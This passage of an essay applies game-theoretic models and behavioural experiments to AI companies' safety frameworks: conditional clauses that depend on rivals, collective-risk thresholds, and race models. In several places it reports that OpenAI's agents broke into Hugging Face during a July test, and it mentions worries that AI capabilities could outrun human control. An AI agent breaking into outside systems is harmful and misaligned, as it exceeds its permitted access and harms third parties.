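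The timing points more to common demand. Only three developers published frameworks in the eight months before Seoul, and at least six published their first in the month of the Paris deadline. Even the early frameworks appeared close to summits. In October 2023, days before the first AI safety summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on its policy. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies for that summit.

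Legal requirements have since changed what the documents contain. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle that risk by other means. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet new rules in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess. These rules can explain why OpenAI restored something close to what it had removed from its voluntary framework, without assuming that it copied a successful rival.

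Copying and demand are hard to separate completely, because the first companies to act helped create the demand. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months", which is about right for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took longer. Anthropic also says the voluntary frameworks informed the laws in California, New York and the EU that now require such frameworks.

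Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this process a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as getting AI companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same happen through customers and the media.

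This would mean that companies copy a successful rival, with success measured in recruits instead of profits. They would also be responding to the same demand, since the same candidates have offers from several companies. Amodei adds that the mechanism works better for the leading company, as the imitation model would predict. However, he has an obvious interest in the claim, and he doesn't say how many practices spread this way or how many didn't. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. It probably favours publishing a framework over delaying a model, unless the company announces the delay.

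A recent case has the same ambiguity. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Two months later OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, or it may have been responding to a White House accord that, according to Amodei, had called for similar steps across the industry. OpenAI also had a reason of its own. During a test in July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident and the growing abilities of the company's next model as the reasons for stronger safeguards. The three explanations don't include learning from one's own accident, and neither does a model in which players change only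 by looking at others.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

The current frameworks of all three companies make some safeguards depend on what other developers do. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition sets a low floor, because several companies with this clause could all relax their safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than those of the least careful developer in the industry.

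Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate procedure for this. When the company decides whether misuse risk is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company does not promise to disclose when it relies on this argument. The framework does not list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for releasing models that could automate AI research, although the company may still match its security to that of similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

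Anthropic went further in February 2026 and restructured its whole policy around the problem. Until then it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes two promises to delay development that depend on competitors:

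- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.

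Anthropic does not promise to delay in the intermediate case, where a close rival has weak safeguards, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover.

Anthropic explained its policy change in terms of what its own restraint would achieve. It cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore responding to a free-rider it expected to meet, whereas an imitator copies a free-rider whose higher earnings it can already observe.

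Cost mattered too. Anthropic had introduced the safeguards it calls ASL-3, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. As an example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest of its security standards for protecting models "currently not possible". GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

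The clauses also imply which threshold the companies assume. In the four-company example, three contributors are enough, so a company that sees the other three contributing does best by stopping. Anthropic instead promises to match its competitors if all of them are careful. That is a best response only if every company's contribution is necessary, which makes the threshold four out of four. Google DeepMind similarly writes that some of its safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Under this threshold, a company is pivotal only when all the others contribute. Anthropic's promise for when it is far ahead also fits, since a company alone at the frontier is pivotal by itself.

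These promises stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. By "highly capable", Anthropic means roughly that AI has automated its research staff's work or doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, concluded that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning level for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this level. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the level, but called that assessment uncertain.

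Even so, probably neither promise requires a delay. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, strong evidence that every competitor has catastrophic risk under control would also be hard to find. Anthropic may know more than it has published, but on the public evidence the most likely situation lies between these two, and that is the situation for which Anthropic promised least.

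### How people change strategy in experiments

The companies' clauses depend on what rivals do, not on what those rivals earn. Experiments suggest that people often behave the same way, although the first attempt to measure this seemed to favour imitation based on earnings.

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, placed 16 players on a virtual four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. For 25 rounds they played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating but all earn more if everyone cooperates. After each round, players could see what their neighbours had done and earned. The experimenters estimated the copying rule from the many different combinations of earnings on the grid. Players were more likely to switch to a strategy when it had earned more for a neighbour,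 roughly as the models assume. They also switched for no apparent reason much more often than most modellers allow for.

Later work cast doubt on whether people copy successful neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 volunteers play a similar game, 625 on a large grid and 604 on a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others. Copying should have led to more cooperation on the uneven network, as it did on a similar network in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, but cooperation was about the same on both.

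Grujić and colleagues (2014) then analysed these two experiments together with a third, in which 169 people played on a 13-by-13 grid. They found no significant evidence in any of the three that players copied neighbours who earned more. Instead, in all three, players were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just cooperated, especially if the players had just cooperated themselves. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles this pattern as much as it resembles a best response, and the text alone doesn't show which it is.

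People do imitate in some settings, and the outcome depends heavily on whom they can see. In *Imitation—theory and experimental evidence*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) had people run firms in markets of three. Some players saw the results of the rivals in their own market, and others saw the results of players in the same position in other markets. Those who saw their own rivals competed harder, which lowered everyone's profits. The experiment reproduced the difference between one group and many groups, since copying a direct rival led to worse results than copying someone in the same position elsewhere. Players were also more likely to copy when the difference in earnings was larger.

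Volunteers in these experiments made quick decisions for small sums. An AI company revises its framework over months, with lawyers, a board and sometimes outside reviewers, and can consider what would happen if it acted differently. That should make blind copying rarer, though the company's forecasts may still be wrong.

### Comparing with what a switch would earn

Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, model players who ask that question. At each step one randomly chosen player considers a randomly chosen alternative strategy and works out what it would earn by switching while everyone else stayed put. It then switches with

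probability of switching = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (earnings after switching − earnings now)))

This is the imitation formula, except that it uses what the player would earn after switching instead of what another player earns now. With only two strategies, the rule amounts to best response with occasional mistakes, which become rarer as β grows.

The method works in a single group, with no wider population, because players don't need to copy one another. Couto and colleagues devised it for games between unequal players, who may be unable to copy each other because their options differ, or unwise to do so because their incentives differ. They developed it for two players, and Couto and Pal (2023) extended it to larger groups.

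Take the four-company example again, with its cost of 0.1, threshold of three and risk of 90%, and suppose that β is 10. A free-rider that would gain nothing by contributing compares 0.1 with 0, and switches anyway 27% of the time. A pivotal contributor compares 0.9 with the 0.1 it would have after stopping, and stops about once in 3,000 times. The remaining probabilities follow in the same way:

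| Contributors now | A free-rider that reconsiders starts | A contributor that reconsiders stops | Next step adds a contributor | Next step loses one | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | – | 27% | – | 0.06% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 20% | 18% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 73% | 50% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.03% | 7% | 0.03% | 91.4% |
| 4 | – | 73% | – | 73% | 8.4% |

The two columns for the next step take account of which company is chosen to reconsider. With one contributor, for example, the chance of choosing a free-rider is three in four, and three-quarters of 27% is 20%.

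At least three companies contribute 99.8% of the time. The number of contributors varies between zero and two until a third company joins, and then almost never falls below three. At a β of 5, at least three companies contribute 94% of the time, compared with about 20% when the same companies imitated one another at that strength and occasionally switched at random.

A short calculation shows when this works. Give every arrangement of the four companies a score:

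score = r (if at least three contribute) − c × (number of contributors)

With endowments of 1, a company's switch changes its own earnings by exactly as much as it changes the score, so in the long run the time spent in each arrangement is proportional to e^(β × score). An arrangement with three contributors scores r − 3c, and one with no contributors scores zero. If earnings strongly influence choices, the companies therefore spend most of their time with three contributors when r is greater than 3c (0.3 in the example), and with none when r is smaller. An equilibrium requires only that r be greater than 0.1, so at a risk of 0.2 three contributors would have no reason to change. Yet with a β of 10, the group meets its threshold only 33% of the time at that risk.

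Unequal costs can even help. If contributing costs one company 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, the group still meets the threshold more than 99% of the time, and about 85% of the time the company with the higher cost is the only free-rider. With equal costs, each company is equally likely to be the free-rider. Couto and colleagues found something similar in a two-player game about who volunteers first, where the player with the lower cost learned to act immediately.

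The long-run figures don't include the initial wait, though. Starting with no contributors, the companies take about 20 steps on average to reach three, which is two and a half years if each company reviews its policy every six months. They get there only by mistake, since the first two to contribute lose by it. At a β of 50, mistakes are so rare that the average wait is over 15,000 steps, or about 1,900 years. Companies that calculate more carefully would keep a good arrangement longer but take far longer to reach it. If the disaster could strike during the wait, with the example's 90% risk, it would probably happen before three companies were contributing. A promise to contribute if others do could shorten the wait, because a company could then commit itself without risking a contribution that achieved nothing.

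The wait is also longer if all four companies must contribute, as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reasoning implies. At a β of 10, they still succeed about 98% of the time in the long run, but getting there takes about 112 steps, or 14 years if each company holds a review every six months.

Introspection also requires each company to estimate what it would earn by acting differently. A company that puts the risk at 5% would conclude that even a pivotal contribution is not worth 0.1. The other companies can succeed without it if the threshold is three, but one such company can prevent the group from succeeding if the threshold is four.

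## Negotiation experiments with a known and an unknown danger point

In the examples so far, the four companies always know how many of them must contribute. Real developers don't know this, and governments negotiating over the climate face the same problem. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this uncertainty matters by having groups of people negotiate over a danger point that only some groups knew.

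### Ten players and 150 poker chips

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each also had €20 in a fund they could not spend, so that nobody could end up owing money. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten members, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

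Each student first proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, they all decided at the same time how many chips to buy. They played for money only once.

The experiment had four versions, with ten groups in each. Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For others, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. Every value in a range was equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked one after the students had bought their chips.

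| What players did not know | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than they had pledged. When it was unknown, only four of 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. That chance was at most 20%, and all four failed. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others, then bought about half as much.

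### Why the danger point matters more than the size of the loss

With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. Each player ends with €32.50 if everyone buys that many and €16 if nobody buys any. A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy their share saves €6, but gives up €0.75 in returns and loses €15. Nobody gains by withholding their share, so players only need to agree on the better of two equilibria, and talking is usually enough for that. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) describes this as nature enforcing the agreement, and attributes the failures at high risk in the 2008 experiment mainly to the players' inability to communicate.

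When the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range raises the chance of safety by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from this, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten members together gain €2 from it, so the group would do best to buy 200 chips, yet no member gains by paying for an expensive one. Cheap chips alone can bring the group only to 100, and the danger starts to fall only beyond that point. A purely selfish player would therefore buy no chips of either kind. Real players did buy chips, but mostly cheap ones.

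Uncertainty about the loss has no such effect. The average loss is €15 whether or not players know the exact figure, and a player who can complete the 150 chips still determines whether the group avoids the loss. Barrett's real-life example is the Millennium Bug, where the threshold was certain but nobody knew how bad the consequences of missing it would be. However, the students were all given the same range of losses. AI companies may disagree about the average loss, and one that expects a small loss has less reason to contribute even when it knows the threshold.

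Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, turned this reasoning into a precise prediction. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip cuts the danger by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return. Buying it therefore pays when 15/w is more than 0.95, or when w is less than about 15.8. They tested ranges on both sides of that line:

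| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

At a width of 10, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. At a width of 20, every group failed. The first and last rows appear to repeat the 2012 results, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

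An unknown danger point undermines cooperation only when each player's own loss is small compared with the cost of covering the whole range of possible danger points. With the widest range, a loss of €95 per player instead of €15 would have been enough to make expensive chips worth buying. Barrett notes that if the possible loss were unlimited, every country should want to act whatever the others did. But a company deciding purely on its own earnings can't lose more than everything it has.

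An unknown threshold still raised contributions, though not enough to prevent disaster. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) also ran the game with no threshold, so that chips brought only their €0.05 returns. Those groups bought 49 chips on average. Groups facing an unknown threshold bought 77, an increase of more than half.

### Learning where the danger point lies

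Developers may learn more about a danger as they get closer to it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 40 groups of six people in Australia. Their game had ten rounds, with proposals and pledges before the first and sixth. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range:

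| Information about the target | Average total given | Groups that would have met a $120 target |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions. With so few groups, the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. Just two of the ten groups given the precise warning reached $132, the amount needed to be safe.

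Uncertainty did less damage here than in the groups of ten. The smaller groups may partly explain this, but these players also saw what everyone gave in each round. The range of possible danger points also started at zero, so even the first dollar given lowered the risk a little.

For AI, there is no agreed range of possible danger points to narrow. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that an unknown threshold did the most harm when players also didn't know the probabilities of its possible values. Early and credible commitments helped groups cope.

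A developer could also pay to learn more, for instance by funding research on dangerous capabilities. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to Santos and Pacheco's model. Players in groups of eight could buy exact knowledge of the threshold before deciding whether to contribute a tenth of their endowment. Information that cost 1% of the endowment made groups more successful at almost every level of risk, but information that cost as much as a contribution made them less successful. The information is never worth more to the buyer than the cost of a contribution, because a player can always contribute without it. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation became established at lower levels of risk, which is a reason for developers to publish what they learn about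 dangerous capabilities.

### Risk that falls in equal steps

Perhaps there is no danger point to find. Suppose that the risk is r when nobody contributes and falls by the same amount with each contributor, reaching zero when all n players contribute. With an endowment of 1, a player who contributes reduces its own expected loss by r/n and pays c, whatever the others do. Contributing therefore pays when

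r/n > c

At a risk of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, a contribution is worth 0.225 to each player in a group of four, more than twice its cost. In a group of ten it is worth only 0.09, so nobody contributes, even though all ten would end with 0.9 instead of 0.1 if everyone did. At these values, a contribution is worth more to the contributor than it costs only in groups of eight or fewer.

For four companies that choose their best response, equal steps are easier than a sharp threshold. The first contribution pays as well as the last, so no company has to wait for others to start. (If the four imitate one another instead, free-riding still spreads.)

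The same condition applies to a sharp threshold whose location is unknown. If the number of contributors needed is equally likely to be one, two, three or four, each company has a one in four chance of being pivotal, however many others contribute. Fernández Domingos and colleagues derive a slightly stricter condition, r > (n + 1)c, because they include the possibility that the group is safe with no contributors. For four companies, the risk must then exceed 0.5 instead of 0.4. Under either condition, at a risk of 0.9 a company would do best to contribute even if it had no idea how many contributors were needed, so the collapse of cooperation among ten students need not carry over to four developers.

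A small group of companies can therefore have reason to contribute even when the threshold is unknown, but only if each company would itself lose enough in a disaster. If the disaster destroys a fraction m of each endowment, the condition becomes r × m/n > c. For four companies, m must be more than 44%. A company that expected the public to bear most of the harm would not contribute.

The reason there are few companies also matters. If ten equal companies merge into four, each new company has 2.5 times as much to lose and 2.5 times the cost, so contributing is worthwhile. But if six of the ten close and the remaining four must cover the whole cost of averting the disaster, contributing would cost each one 0.25 for a benefit of 0.225, so none contributes. The group may also be larger than four. If the risk depended equally on all twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, a contribution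 would be worth 0.075, less than it costs.

There is some evidence from human players that small groups do better. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, had students in China play for ten rounds in groups of two, five or ten. Each player had 20 units, and the group had to reach a known target, averaging ten units per player, or face a 50% risk of losing whatever they had kept. Without fines for free-riding, players gave about 7.6 units in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten, and larger groups failed more often. The payoffs don't explain this, because in a group of any size, a player whose partners all gave ten could expect to keep ten units whether they gave ten or nothing. Players in larger groups probably found it harder to trust that everyone else would give enough.

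### Steep and gentle risk curves

The equal-steps result assumes that a company either pays a fixed cost or pays nothing. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, let players give any amount. Suppose that disaster is certain if nobody gives anything, and that the risk falls linearly with total contributions, reaching zero when everyone gives their whole endowment. In equilibrium, each of n players gives 1/(n + 1) of their endowment. Four players would each give a fifth, leaving the risk at 80%, although they would all be better off if each gave half.

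Hagel and colleagues conclude that contributions depend on how steep the risk curve is relative to the number of players. For a smooth curve with a steep section in the middle, they calculated that five players would each give 44% of their endowment, although 72% would be best for the group. With a curve twice as steep, each player would give 63%, nearly the best amount of 64%. A sharp threshold is the steepest case and can sustain contributions in a group of any size if the risk is high enough.

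Barrett's model of gradual climate damage also allows contributions of any size, and each extra unit costs a country more than the last. A treaty can hold every country to the best joint effort only if there are at most three countries. With four countries and the model's benefit and cost parameters both set to 1, a country earns 8 by staying in the treaty and 9.5 by leaving, even though the other three cut back in response. Under the same model, a treaty could not hold four frontier developers to their best joint effort.

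With fixed contributions, the shape of the curve still determines where best responders can end up. These are five possibilities for four companies at a cost of 0.1:

| How the risk falls | Risk with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 contributors | Stable number of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, at three | 90%, 90%, 90%, 0%, 0% | 0 or 3 |
| All at once, at four | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 0% | 0 or 4 |
| In equal steps | 90%, 67.5%, 45%, 22.5%, 0% | 4 |
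| Mostly at first | 90%, 45%, 20%, 5%, 0% | 3 |
| Mostly at the end | 90%, 85%, 70%, 40%, 0% | 0 or 4 |

In the last row, the first company to contribute loses only 0.05, and the second gains by joining it. When the risk falls all at once with the fourth contributor, three companies must contribute at a loss before the fourth has a reason to contribute.

In the grid model by Chen and colleagues, a more sudden drop in risk helped contributors only when the target was moderate. The risk in a group with S contributors and a target of T is

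risk = tanh(h × (T − S))

until the group reaches the target, when it drops to zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and a larger h makes the final drop more sudden.

When all five members had to contribute to reach the target (T = 4.5) and contributing cost 0.2, contributors died out at h = 0.1. Under the formula, this happens because each contribution lowers the risk by less than 10 percentage points, which is worth less than 0.2. The result does not isolate the effect of gradual risk, because a low h also reduces the risk with no contributors to 42%. At h = 0.8, where everyone ended up contributing, the risk is 38% with four contributors and 83% with three. At h = 10, where contributors died out again, the risk is almost 100% in both cases.

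Contributors on the grid succeed because players in neighbouring groups copy them, but four developers facing one disaster have no neighbouring groups. Partial safety also helps players who choose their best response to what others do, however. At h = 0.8, a player gains by contributing once three others do, while at h = 10 it gains only once four others do.

### Does AI risk have a threshold?

AI companies' safety frameworks contain many thresholds, but these are administrative lines. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and there is no reason to think the danger jumps at exactly double. A model can plausibly cross a line while its catastrophic risk stays low, as METR concluded about Anthropic's July models. Serious incidents can also happen before a company declares that a model has crossed a line, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

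An administrative line can't by itself have the same effect as the 150-chip threshold. Crossing a real tipping point brings the loss automatically, but crossing an administrative line has no consequences for a company unless someone enforces it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because one set by politics would not be credible.

The automation of AI research is the most plausible candidate for a real tipping point. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said the size of this effect is hard to predict. Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking personally, expects AI's ability to create better AI to reach a critical point, "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

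Suppose that one unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce another k units, which produce k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A small change in k can therefore change the total greatly, and smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a critical point ahead.

But the same arithmetic also allows for slow change. If k were 1.1 and each round of improvement took six months, progress per round would be only 46% higher after two years. k could also fall again as the easy improvements run out or experiments use up the computing power. And faster progress is not in itself a disaster, since the danger also depends on what the systems can do and how well people control them.

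Other signatories describe a danger that is already growing step by step. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly increase the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and worries that the margin for error will shrink. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, points to tests in which AI agents find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software.

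These comments are informed opinions, not measurements of the risk curve. A gradual curve seems to fit cyberattacks better, because AI agents have already caused harm and can cause more as they improve. For automated research, a sudden change is a serious possibility, but nobody knows the point at which it would come. A company deciding today would have to treat it much like a gradual risk, since each advance adds to the chance of crossing that point. If researchers could locate the point precisely, companies would face a coordination problem, as did the students who knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings can fail, give false alarms, or come too late to act on.

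### What modest demands can achieve

If the risk is gradual, modest demands are useful because each one that companies meet makes everyone a little safer. But companies won't necessarily be more willing to meet them. When risk falls in a straight line, a demand that costs half as much also does half as much good, so a company that would refuse the full demand would refuse the smaller one too. It is better to start with the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. In the game without a threshold, 36% of players bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the cheap price.

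When the danger point is sharp and known, a modest target can be worthless, because a group that buys 140 chips when it needs 150 pays for them and still loses €15 per member. When the danger point is sharp but unknown, a modest target may give the group some chance of safety. But in the experiments, lowering the target did little to secure compliance. Many players proposed fewer than 200 chips because they thought a lower target would be more credible, yet on average their groups bought less than half of what they had proposed.

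Splitting a demanding target into stages may work better. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a compulsory halfway target made groups modestly more likely to reach the final one. The grid model also suggests that demanding targets need some reward for partial success. Negotiators can't change how contributions affect the danger, but they can make any penalties they add lighter for a near miss than for doing nothing.

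If a single developer could cross the danger point alone, everyone would have to hold back. A modest agreement should then keep the cost to each company low but still require all of them to join. The first three companies to hold back would have less to lose, but if no others followed, the risk would still be 90%.

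## Race models in which developers create the risk

In the collective-risk models, the danger is external, but frontier developers add to it through their work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

In race models, developers choose how careful to be. Being careful slows them down, and the chance of disaster depends on their choices. These models are a better test of the advice to make the danger visible because they include a reward for continuing despite the danger.

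### When the winner's precautions decide for everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster for every team.

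Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

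safety level = μ / (e × n)

If μ/(ne) is more than 1, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity, the teams choose complete safety. With four teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving e lowers that chance to 50%, as does doubling μ, which increases the importance of capability relative to cutting corners.

Adding teams increases the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the disaster it would cause by winning. Small groups help here for much the same reason as in the collective-risk game, which is that each member's choice is more likely to decide the outcome.

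Information about capabilities also increases the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions to stay in the race. If all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the best two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with one just under 0.3, and a nearly 30% chance of success is better than losing. The leader can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

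With μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameters. With four teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 3, the chance of disaster is 10% if teams know only their own capability and 28% if they know everyone's.

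This result is not an argument against publicising the danger itself, because a worse disaster lowers enmity, e. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −D. On the model's scale, this gives e = 1/(1 + D). With four teams that know no capabilities and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when D is 1 and zero when D is 3. If all capabilities are public, the chance also falls as D rises, reaching 39% when D is 3. A worse disaster makes every team more careful, as long as the team would much rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. A team that considers losing as bad as the disaster has an enmity of 1 however bad the disaster is.

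### A population of safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers, from a population of 100, competing for supremacy in some domain of AI. Developers then copy those who earn more. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and pays a safety cost in each. An unsafe one avoids that cost and works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and each round also brings some sales. An unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the main version, the setback harms only that developer.

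In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. The prize is so large that the sales hardly matter. With a setback risk of 60%, a developer's average prize money per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 a round each. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it earns 60 a round on average. A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

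Two conditions mark out where this conflict occurs. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/s

and imitation favours safety when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone above it, developers come to act safely without regulation. In the innovation zone below it, they act unsafely and earn more by doing so.

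Developers that choose the best response to their rival would avoid the dilemma in part of the dilemma zone. Once the setback risk passes 67%, switching to unsafe development against a safe rival earns less than the 50 a round from staying safe, so two developers that are already safe have no reason to change. Developers that imitate others still drift towards unsafe development until the risk reaches 78%, because they compare average payoffs, which include meetings with unsafe rivals where a safe developer earns nothing.

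The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers in each race, because a safe developer gets a share of the prize only if everyone in its race is safe. Repeating the calculation for races among four developers raises the zone's upper limit from 78% to 92%.

The assumption that a safe developer gets none of the prize, even when its unsafe rival suffers a setback, tilts these results towards unsafe development. If the safe developer inherited the prize after a setback, it would expect 60 a round against an unsafe rival in the example, and staying safe would be the better reply. Whether safe development is the better choice in a race therefore depends a great deal on whether the safe developer is still in business, with something to sell, after the unsafe one fails.

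### Short races, long races and the cost of regulation

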